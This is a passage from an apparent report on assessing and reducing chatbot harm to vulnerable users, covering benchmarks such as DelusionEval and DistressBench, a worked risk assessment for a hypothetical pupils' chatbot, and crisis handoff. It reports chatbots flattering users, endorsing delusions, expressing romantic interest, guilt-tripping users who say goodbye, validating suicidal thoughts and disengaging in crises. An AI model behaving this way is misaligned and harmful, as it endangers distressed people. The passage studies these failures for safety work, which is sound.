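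Neither company's figures show how often its chatbot hurt anyone. OpenAI's figures describe users' apparent condition, and many of those users would have been suicidal or unwell without ChatGPT. Anthropic's are closer to a measure of harm, but "potential" is judged from the text, without knowing what the user went on to believe or do.

Rare events are also hard to count, as OpenAI warned when it published its estimates. Suppose that 150 in every 100,000 users are planning suicide, and that software detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The provider would report a rate of 1.1%, more than seven times the true rate, and only about one in eight flagged users would be in danger. A small change to the software could therefore change the published rate more than a real change among users would. For this reason,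 a provider should have people check a sample of the flagged conversations and some unflagged ones.

### Replaying real conversations

Likelihood also depends on how the chatbot responds to a vulnerable person. *DelusionEval*, by Moore and colleagues, tests this with real conversations from 18 of the people whose chat logs the team had studied earlier. It uses 677 excerpts, 589 of them unique, averaging about 19 messages each.

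For each user message, the model under test receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. A second model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply, and the software then discards it. The next test uses the original transcript, including the original chatbot's replies. In a stretch with ten user messages, each model therefore writes ten replies, none of which affects the next.

The test covers 16 behaviours, of which the last two are desirable:

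- Sycophancy: praising the user, restating the user's ideas in flattering terms, giving them grand significance, dismissing evidence against them, and saying that others admire the user.
- Delusion: endorsing a delusional belief, misrepresenting the chatbot's sentience, misrepresenting its abilities, and bringing in metaphysical themes.
- Relationship: expressing romantic interest, expressing friendship, and claiming a unique connection with the user.
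- Harm: helping with self-harm, helping with violence, discouraging self-harm, and discouraging violence.

The table shows the percentage of replies that contained each of five of these behaviours. Each column uses a different set of conversations, which the researchers chose because the original chatbot had shown that column's behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Helped with violence | Discouraged self-harm |
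|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 14.6 | 28.0 |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, shows why a provider shouldn't combine these results into one safety score. It rarely endorsed delusions or expressed romantic interest, so a provider that checked only for bad behaviour would have ranked it among the best. But it discouraged self-harm in fewer than 6% of its replies.

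A provider also cannot assume that a newer or larger model is safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-5.4 Mini did slightly better than the full GPT-5.4 on the delusion and relationship categories as a whole. Extra reasoning before each reply made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's results.

Several behaviours got worse in longer conversations, which a test that stops at 20 messages would miss. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies at the normal length, and in 41.1% when Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages before the conversation. When they controlled for bad replies already in the conversation, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour by about 6.

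The rates are per reply, so the 30% doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 ignored 30% of suicidal users. A model that discouraged self-harm in one reply and asked a gentle question in the next would be marked as failing on the second. The self-harm column is also based on just 40 conversations from six people. On a sample that humans had labelled earlier, the scoring model agreed with the majority about 80% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.51.

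The comparison with the original chatbots makes every model look better than it should, because the researchers picked conversations in which the originals had behaved badly. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, showed delusional behaviour in 50% of its replies when retested, against 86% in the originals. Selection explains some of the gap. The rest may come from things that the test leaves out, such as the system prompt and saved memories, in which case the test underestimates how often the finished products behave this way. A provider should therefore test its whole chatbot, not only the model it rents.

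A single run of the test in the study cost between $34 and $228, depending on the model. A small company could afford that, even if it repeated the test after every update.

### Simulated users and posing as children

The user's messages in a replayed conversation are fixed, so they don't change in response to the model being tested. If that model gently questions a user's theory, the user's next message still responds to the original chatbot's praise. *DelusionEval* therefore measures how well a model recovers from a conversation that has already gone wrong with another chatbot, which matters if chatbots tend to stay consistent with their own earlier replies. It can't show whether the model would have let the conversation reach that point.

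A provider can assess this risk by testing the chatbot with simulated users, because their messages respond to the chatbot's replies. It can also run the same scenario with the chatbot's memory on and off. Moore and colleagues describe several such tests, including one by Paech in which every model tested reinforced delusions and one by Aquilina and colleagues that compares ways of reducing them.

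The weakness of these tests is that simulated users may not behave like real people, who joke, change the subject and come back days later with a different worry. The simulated user in *SPINE*, for example, was designed to be stubborn. A model playing "a lonely 14-year-old" may produce a caricature, and the chatbot may detect from this that it is being tested. These tests are better for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for predicting how many children a chatbot will harm.

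Campaigners have tested live services by posing as children. In 2025 researchers for ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative spent 50 hours talking to characters on Character.AI, using accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT. It also repeatedly sent the underlying model 60 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and judged 53% of the 1,200 responses harmful.

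Such tests have an advantage over laboratory work because they go through the actual app, with its sign-up page, age checks, filters and system prompt. One bad transcript is enough to prove that a failure can happen. But the testers went looking for failures, so "one every four and a half minutes" is not the rate an ordinary child would encounter, and the 53% applies only to people who ask those 60 questions. The testers were also adults, and the campaigners decided what counted as harmful. A provider that receives such a report should treat it much like a serious complaint, by reproducing the failure and then searching its records for similar cases.

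### A worked assessment

Marlow is a hypothetical homework assistant for pupils aged 11 to 18, with 400,000 UK users in a typical week. It remembers earlier conversations. Pupils can give it a persona, such as a strict tutor or an older cousin, and publish that persona for other users, which makes Marlow a user-to-user service. Marlow's provider rents the language model from a developer. Whether the Act covers Marlow's private replies depends on how the dispute over user-made characters is resolved, but the provider assesses all of them because the danger to a pupil is the same either way.

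| Harm | Pupils most at risk | Likelihood | Severity | First rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow encourages or overlooks suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Those already in distress | Medium | Very high | High |
| Marlow draws a pupil away from friends and family | Lonely pupils and frequent night-time users | Medium | Usually moderate, high for a few | Medium |
| Marlow confirms a delusion or plays a romantic partner | Pupils who are becoming unwell or absorbed in a persona | Low, but poorly known at this age | High | Medium |
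| Marlow gives false information about health, the law or where to find help | Anyone who acts on it | High | Usually low, occasionally severe | Medium |

Only the first of these closely matches a category in Ofcom's list, so a provider that completed only the official form could miss most of the other three.

An estimate of the first harm's likelihood can start from OpenAI's 0.15%, which would mean 600 pupils a week with signs of suicidal planning. That figure could be much too high or too low, because Marlow's users are younger than ChatGPT's and most of them come for help with algebra. For the second harm, Ofcom's finding that 9% of young chatbot users want company suggests that about 36,000 pupils do. Most of them will come to no harm, so the provider can't treat that number as an estimate of victims.

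Suppose early tests find that Marlow mishandles 5% of conversations in which a pupil mentions suicide. That small share would still affect 30 pupils a week, or nearly 1,200 over a 39-week school year if they are different pupils each time. These numbers make the high rating hard to dispute, even though 99.99% of pupils would have no such conversation in any given week.

Next, the company runs simulated pupils through conversations that last several "days", with Marlow saving memories between days. It runs each scenario four times, once for each combination of memory and personas being on or off, to find out which feature makes the conversations more harmful. It also replays real conversations, although those in *DelusionEval* came mostly from people talking to GPT-4o and may not resemble a chat that began with fractions. Staff then pose as pupils in the live app. Finally, people trained to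 protect children read a sample of real conversations, with safeguards for the pupils' privacy.

If a provider tests 300 conversations and none goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (a rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of tests). For Marlow, that would affect six pupils a week. With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit falls to 0.1%, or about 23 pupils in a school year. These estimates assume that the test conversations resemble real ones.

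Before it has the results, the company should decide what would change each rating, because it will be tempted to move the threshold afterwards. It might lower the suicide rating to medium after 3,000 clean tests of long conversations with memory on, provided that the review of real conversations supported this. One confirmed case in which Marlow helped a pupil to self-harm would return the rating to high, regardless of the test results. For the second harm, the company could give memory to a random half of new users. If those pupils became less willing to take problems to friends or family, the rating should go up.

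Marlow's annual review is a minimum. The Act also requires the company to update its assessment when Ofcom makes a significant change to the relevant Risk Profile, as it did in June 2026, and to carry out a new one before making any significant change to the service. For Marlow, significant changes would probably include giving the chatbot a longer memory or a voice, lowering the minimum age or switching to a different model. Ofcom says removing a safeguard might count as well. The company should also set its own triggers for a review, such as a serious complaint or a jump in use after midnight.

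The hardest trigger to notice is a change somebody else makes. The developer may update the model that Marlow's company rents. In the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, one interface behaved in the opposite way two months after the first test. The company could ask for a contract term requiring notice of updates, and rerun a small set of test conversations every week in case the notice doesn't come.

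## Which design changes make conversations safer?

Once Marlow's provider knows which conversations go wrong, it can change the model, the model's input text or the app around it. Most of these changes also take something away from the user, such as fast replies, a warm tone or a companion chatbot's memory of last week's conversations.

### Checking answers before the user sees them

A provider can prevent some false answers by supplying the risky details itself instead of letting the model write them. If a pupil asks Marlow for the phone number of a local youth service, the software can insert the number from a list that staff keep up to date. This works only for questions that staff foresaw. For other questions, the chatbot can answer from pages it retrieves, but the EBU's examples show that it may still misreport them.

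Software can catch some of those errors in the draft reply. Quotations are the easiest to check, because a program can search the page for the exact words and remove any quotation it doesn't find. Checking a paraphrase requires a second model, which judges whether the passage supports the claim and will sometimes be wrong. Either check delays the reply. Citations are more useful if the app shows the supporting sentence beside the claim, since a user is more likely to read one sentence than to search a long page.

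When no source supports an answer, the chatbot can express doubt or decline to answer. A warning helps only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, because users will soon ignore one that appears on everything. Declining whenever two attempts at the same question disagree, as Kalai and colleagues did, doubles the computing and withholds some correct answers. Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers are wrong, and that this method blocks 15 of them along with 8 of the 80 correct ones. Losing those correct answers is worthwhile for questions about medicine doses but not for questions about films, so a provider could make the chatbot decline more readily on some subjects than on others.

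Factual errors seem to be falling. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models released in August, a grading model with web access checked replies to three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy questions, conversations in which users had reported errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. OpenAI chose the conversations with reported errors because earlier models had made mistakes in them, which favours any new model, but this explains less of the improvement on the other two sets. OpenAI doesn't say what caused the improvement, so the results aren't evidence for any particular design change.

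### Training a chatbot to disagree

A company that trains its own model can reward it for disagreeing. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people wanted advice about their own lives. A model classified 9% of them as containing sycophancy, but the share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. The share was 18% when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they did not.

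Anthropic then created artificial conversations about relationships that copied the ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. In tests that began partway through real sycophantic conversations, the resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic had changed many other things between the models, so it can't say how much this training contributed.

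Disagreement can make a chatbot less pleasant. When Anthropic had three models from late 2025 continue older conversations, Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Haiku's training had emphasised pushback, which could feel excessive to users, and Anthropic had reduced it in Opus. (The company hadn't selected conversations with bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.)

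A provider can also discourage its chatbot from making particular statements. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behaviour, lists replies that make the chatbot seem more human, present it as better than human company or try to keep the user talking. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a three-week trial, found that people who saw a chatbot as more human also reported that it affected their relationships more. That is a reason to limit a chatbot's claims of love or sentience, though people who wanted company were more inclined to see it as human in the first place.

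OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when users become attached to it. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update led to about 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standard on emotional reliance. Rules like this need some exception for fiction, but the case of the user who fell in love with a screenplay character shows that the exception can't cover everything that begins as fiction.

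### A delusion score that changes the reply

Software can also estimate the user's state and pass the estimate to the model. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built a score for delusion-related language and tested whether it could change the course of a conversation.

They began with 3,000 posts from the website Reddit. Half came from forums about experiences such as paranoia, hallucinations and feeling unreal, and half from forums about subjects such as engineering and cooking. A language model converted each post into 384 numbers representing its meaning. A classifier then learned a weight for each number, using the standard formula for logistic regression:

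DelusionScore = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

Here x is the list of numbers, w·x is their weighted total and b is a constant. The score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that a text resembles the delusion-related posts. A message about feeling that the world was unreal scored about 0.94, and a technical message scored about 0.07. Two of the researchers rated conversation turns on a five-point scale, and the score matched their rating 76% of the time.

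Shimgekar and colleagues simulated vulnerable people to avoid exposing real ones to harm. They chose 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in the delusion-related forums, and matched them with users who didn't discuss mental health but were similar in activity, vocabulary and subject matter. A small GPT model used five of each person's old posts to imitate them, and talked for 34 turns with GPT-5, a small Llama model or a small Qwen model. In the intervention, the software scored the simulated user's latest message and put the score in the chatbot's prompt.

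| Chatbot | Vulnerable users: change in score per turn | Comparison users | Vulnerable users, with the score in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.013 | −0.019 |
| Llama | +0.018 | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Qwen | +0.020 | −0.012 | −0.017 |

Putting the score in the prompt turned a rise into a fall for all three chatbots. The pattern was the same in conversations of 20 and 50 turns. The paper's text gives slightly steeper falls for the comparison users than its table does.

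Scores rose fastest in conversations about whether reality was fake. The chatbots often replied that some philosophers had proposed simulation theories, or that it could be hard to prove what was real. Those statements are accurate, so a fact-checker would have passed them. When the prompt included the score, the chatbots were more cautious and moved towards asking neutral questions or offering support without confirming the belief.

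The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Scores for vulnerable users averaged 0.75 with GPT-5. With that average, a steady rise of 0.021 per turn would have taken the score to about 1.10 by turn 34, above its maximum of 1, so the rise can't have been steady. In all three models, even the fastest-rising theme rose more slowly than the overall score, which may mean the researchers calculated the two differently.

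It is also unclear how much the score measures delusion. The classifier was trained to tell forums apart, so a chatbot might lower the score just by changing the subject. Because both speakers were language models, the simulated user may have drifted towards its most striking theme without the chatbot's encouragement. The intervention result is more convincing than the original rise because only the prompt differed between the simulations being compared. But a real person might not follow the chatbot's lead as readily as a simulated one.

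OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so nearly all of a detector's flags in ordinary use would be false alarms. That many false alarms might be acceptable if a flag only made the next reply more careful, but not if it blocked the conversation.

### Recovering from a bad reply

No safeguard will prevent every bad reply, so providers also need to plan for what follows one. A chatbot tends to stay consistent with its own earlier messages, so a filter that replaces one bad reply with a sensible one may not be enough. Mehta and colleagues estimate that after a long run of delusional replies, one sensible reply lowers the chance of another delusional one from about 81% to about 62%. Three sensible replies lower it to about 31%, and five to about 18%.

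Anthropic tests how well a new model recovers by having it continue real conversations as if it had written the earlier replies. In conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time and Opus 4.5 91% of the time. Training can apparently reduce the influence of earlier replies, but Opus 4.5 scored only 10% on sycophancy, which suggests that a model may recover well in one kind of conversation and badly in another.

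A simpler remedy is to remove the bad replies from the text the model reads. Starting a new conversation does this, unless saved memories bring the old beliefs back. Software could instead keep the conversation going but replace the older part with a neutral summary that omits the chatbot's endorsements, though the user would lose some continuity.

A chatbot that forgets what a user said earlier also loses warning signs. If Sam's chatbot had started afresh on Saturday, his remark that he was tired of everything might have looked like a complaint about poor sleep. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specialised model that records earlier signs of danger in short factual notes called "safety summaries". OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

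In difficult tests where the danger became clear only across several conversations, OpenAI's update increased safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so 39% could mean a rise from 65% to 90% or from 20% to 28%. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. But the notes averaged only 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken record of suicidal thoughts could affect the chatbot's replies to a user until OpenAI deletes it.

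### Breaks, time limits and reminders

ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since 2025. These suggestions are easy to add but also easy to ignore, and OpenAI's published figures don't separate their effect from the effect of retraining the model. A firm daily limit would be harder to ignore, but evidence is mixed on whether chatting less would help most people.

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to ten minutes a day of either a companion chatbot or word games, and found no significant effect on social health after 21 days. A trial that small would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the size of those in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Providers can also learn little from ten-minute daily sessions about people who talk for five hours. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*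 that a much larger French experiment, which followed more than 12,000 adults for four weeks, found that chatting may leave people lonelier.

Several laws require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI, but the best recent trial of such a label found that it didn't make the chatbot less persuasive. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label and a banner that stayed on screen. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but at least 98% of the people who saw no label also knew they were talking to an AI.

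A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim of persuading them. That cut the shift to 6.3 points. A companion app could similarly tell users, where it is true, that its characters encourage longer conversations. The trial covered short exchanges about politics, so this idea would need testing on people who are attached to a companion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may fade with repetition.

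Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could harm those who are attached to it. In an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. They add that telling an isolated person that their only support isn't human may make them feel more alone. They fear that in extreme cases a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person who died by suicide had expressed in a final message.

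This is an argument about risk, and the two researchers call for trials to find out when reminders help. But *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reviews earlier research that supports part of the argument, in which users became attached even when they understood that the system was artificial. If the law allows it, a provider that must show reminders could at least avoid interrupting someone in distress with one.

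### Age limits on role-play

For users it believes are under 18, OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to take part in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults and disables accounts it confirms belong to children.

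These limits depend on knowing the user's age. A child who lies about their age at sign-up gets the adult version unless software detects the lie, and an adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager gets a teenager's restrictions. The limits also work unevenly. On difficult prompts about eating disorders, 64% of replies from the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant met OpenAI's rules for teenagers, compared with 81% from GPT-5.6 Sol. On difficult prompts about emotional reliance, the figures were 94% and 92% respectively.

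OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in every category of these tests. A month later, however, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that blanket bans and age checks copy ineffective social media rules and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Blocking romantic role-play fits that advice better than blocking all role-play, since most teenagers who role-play with chatbots probably come to no harm.

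### How much the companies' chatbots improved

The table gives the share of replies or test conversations that met each company's own standard. The companies chose difficult cases, so failures would be rarer in everyday use.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania (OpenAI, October 2025) | 27% (GPT-5, August version) | 92% (GPT-5, October version) |
| Emotional reliance (OpenAI, October 2025) | 50% (GPT-5, August version) | 97% (GPT-5, October version) |
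| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm (Anthropic, late 2025) | 56% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 86% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Simulated users, emotional reliance (OpenAI, August 2026) | 98.9% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June version) | 96.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Simulated users, self-harm (OpenAI, August 2026) | 96.7% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June version) | 90.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Clinicians found smaller gains than OpenAI's automated tests did. They judged that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o on severe mental health symptoms, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The automated tests used a different older model, so the comparison is rough. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can measure progress. In an independent audit of the chat interface, Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o.

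The last row shows that a newer model can be worse. OpenAI says it saw no matching increase in bad replies when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users, and that it was still investigating the difference. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 also did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the system prompt on its own website, but a company that uses these models with its own system prompt wouldn't automatically get that correction.

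### Refusals, lost companions and lost revenue

Published refusal rates are reassuring for critics who worry that these safeguards will make chatbots refuse to discuss anything painful. Anthropic's models from late 2025 refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. However, refusal rates don't measure how often a chatbot responds to a sad remark by lecturing the user.

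Losing a companion is a more serious harm. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year, during a period of isolation. After an update made it colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved for it, despite knowing it wasn't human. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), other users said that chatbots gave them confidence with people, although about a third of the users in that study also reported negative consequences.

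The balance may be worse over a longer period. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being through less contact with people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the users who dropped out may still have fared differently. A provider can reasonably make a companion less possessive, but it should warn users first and change the companion's personality gradually.

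Making a chatbot more reserved may also reduce how much people use it, and so reduce the income of a provider that sells subscriptions or advertising. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment in which giving a chatbot a relational persona increased the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%. People who had come to socialise exchanged 17% to 18% more messages.

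Some design changes, such as removing manipulative replies to goodbyes, are hard to oppose on the user's behalf. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which manipulated users who said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty or describing the character physically holding them back. These tactics significantly increased engagement. A provider could remove them without making its chatbot any less helpful, but it would lose some engagement because some users would leave when they said they were going to.

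## How should a chatbot recognise a crisis and pass the user to human help?

A user who is already in danger needs help that none of these design changes provides. When Sam writes at one in the morning that he is tired of everything, the chatbot has to find out what he means and, if he is thinking of killing himself, help him reach a person. A complete crisis handoff has seven steps, though most users will need only the first few.

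| Step | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a sign of danger, in one message or across many | The model, or a separate filter | It reads each message alone, or mistakes a song lyric for a plan |
| Ask what the user means | The model | It assumes the best or the worst without asking |
| Reply safely | The model, following its training and system prompt | It sympathises with the plan as well as the pain |
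| Offer a local helpline | Software, using a list that staff maintain | The number is wrong, foreign or closed at night |
| Connect the user to a person | Usually the user, who has to make the call | The user doesn't call |
| Review the conversation | Trained staff | They read it too late, or see too little of it |
| Alert a trusted contact, a parent or the police | Staff, under the provider's policy | They alert someone who makes things worse, or nobody |

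OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) covers most of these steps for ChatGPT. Monitoring software scans conversations, and trained staff read the ones it flags. ChatGPT shows crisis lines for the user's area, encourages the user to contact professionals or people they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. The document doesn't mention a counsellor joining the chat, so the user still has to contact help themselves.

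Sam's message is ambiguous, so the second step matters most for him. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to suicidal thoughts, gives instructions for replying to someone at elevated risk. The chatbot should respond warmly to what the person has said, then ask gently and directly about their safety, for example whether they have had thoughts of ending their life. It should also give the number of a crisis line and encourage contact with a professional or someone the person trusts. If Sam only meant that he was worn out, the question would be a minor inconvenience.

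### Ten false alarms for every real crisis

Suppose that 1,000 of every million conversations involve a real crisis, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real crisis | 950 | 50 |
| No crisis | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are right, or about 9%, because real crises are so rare.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what the provider does with a flag. Call p the probability that a flagged user really is in crisis, B the good that an action does if so, and C the harm it does if not. The action is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

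p > C/(B + C)

Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it is a minor annoyance. If showing it to someone who does need it does 100 times as much good as that annoyance does harm, it should be shown whenever the chance of need is above 1/101, or about 1%. A flag that is right 9% of the time passes that threshold. A police visit can humiliate, frighten or even injure a person who was only writing a crime story. If a needless visit does as much harm as a needed one does good, the threshold is 50%. The same flag falls well short of that, and sending officers after every flag would mean more than ten needless visits for each needed one.

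Plans to hurt other people are harder to detect reliably because they are rarer. If ten conversations in a million contained a real plan, the same detector would catch nine or ten of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be correct.

A provider therefore needs to be more certain that a flagged user is in crisis before it does anything drastic, and the easiest way is to ask the user. Suppose the chatbot asks all 10,940 flagged users about suicide, and 80% of those in crisis give a worrying answer, as do 5% of the others. That leaves 760 users in crisis and about 500 false alarms, so 60% of the remaining flags are correct. At five minutes each, staff could read those conversations in 105 hours, compared with 912 hours for all the flagged conversations.

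The other 190 people in crisis told the chatbot they were fine, so everyone who is flagged should see a helpline number, whatever they answer. But the threshold for flagging should not be too low, because users who see the number after every sad remark will stop noticing it.

### What tests of crisis replies have found

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation, they finalised a list of about ten things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of its items and added many of their own. A panel of three language models, at least one of which was also among the 25 tested, judged the replies.

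The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Replies prepared by clinicians who could see the list of criteria met 98.7%. The table leaves out one of the seven kinds of criteria, safety disclaimers, which were on every list partly because of how the researchers set up the drafting.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
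| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Current models are good at avoiding bad replies but much less good at giving useful ones. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, 35.3% of its final replies missed at least one item about directing the user to help. Rein and colleagues looked closely at 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to a person, though often a generic one. This suggests that the models offered no such route in about 2% of all the crises they fully recognised. The models did not do noticeably better as the danger became more urgent, scoring 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was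 acting on it.

The models lost few of these marks through inability. In a follow-up test, the researchers showed each model its own reply beside one that met a criterion it had missed. For criteria worth 85% of the lost marks, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion after reading the criterion's wording, but didn't pick it as the better one to send. Its choice may sometimes have been right, because the researchers found only weak evidence that the scores match clinicians' overall judgement of a reply. Longer replies also scored higher, and adjusting for length would drop the top model from first to seventh. Its median reply was 747 words, which a frightened teenager may not read.

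Models scored lower in conversations with several messages (68.5%) than in single exchanges (74.2%). This is weak evidence that models get worse as a conversation goes on, because most of the longer conversations had only three user messages, and the longer ones may just have been harder. Moore and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that GPT-5.4 failed more often to discourage self-harm when they added 350 earlier messages to the same conversation. Rein and colleagues collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to draw one Google model into bad behaviour and succeeded in 18.

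A reply can include the right phone number and still be dangerous. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports staged conversations with a suicidal teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk from her first message. In the twentieth exchange of another conversation, Grok 4.3 gave two crisis lines but validated her suicidal thoughts in the same reply. That reply would have passed a test that checked only for a helpline.

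### Scripts, wrong numbers and empty promises

Some chatbots disengage when a user most needs a response. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of suicidal thinking, contrary to clinical best practice. The user may feel dismissed and learn that honesty ends the conversation. One product in *DistressBench* sent no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in about a third of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide.

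A scripted reply can shut the user out. In a scenario from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a young man who has left college writes at two in the morning that he doesn't want "a hotline slogan" but doesn't want to be alone with his thoughts either. A small model answered every message with a structured list of advice. It probably should have talked with him for a few messages and then explained what happens when someone calls a hotline.

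The helpline number can be wrong even if the software takes it from a list and not from the model's memory. Staff need to keep track of each line's opening hours and the ages it serves, and the software has to match the line to the user's country. If Sam's chatbot gave him 988, the American crisis line, it would be no use to him in Britain. *DistressBench* assumes American services, so a good score on it doesn't show that a chatbot would give a British user the right number.

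One of the worst things a chatbot can do in a crisis is promise help that isn't coming. Under the instructions in *Risk and Refusal*, the chatbot must never claim that it has contacted anyone or will do so, and must never promise confidentiality. Both rules matter on a service where staff read flagged conversations, because the user could otherwise believe that someone has been alerted when nobody has, or that the conversation is private when staff may read it. Marlow's company probably has nobody on duty at one in the morning, but its chatbot can still offer a helpline that is open, as long as it doesn't imply that someone at the company is monitoring the conversation.

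All these tests end with the chatbot's reply, so they can't show whether a real user would ring the number. A provider could count how many users tap the call button, and ask helplines how many callers say a chatbot sent them. Neither count would show how the call went, but if almost nobody tapped the button, the provider would know that its handoff fails at the fifth step.

### Alerting a parent or a trusted contact

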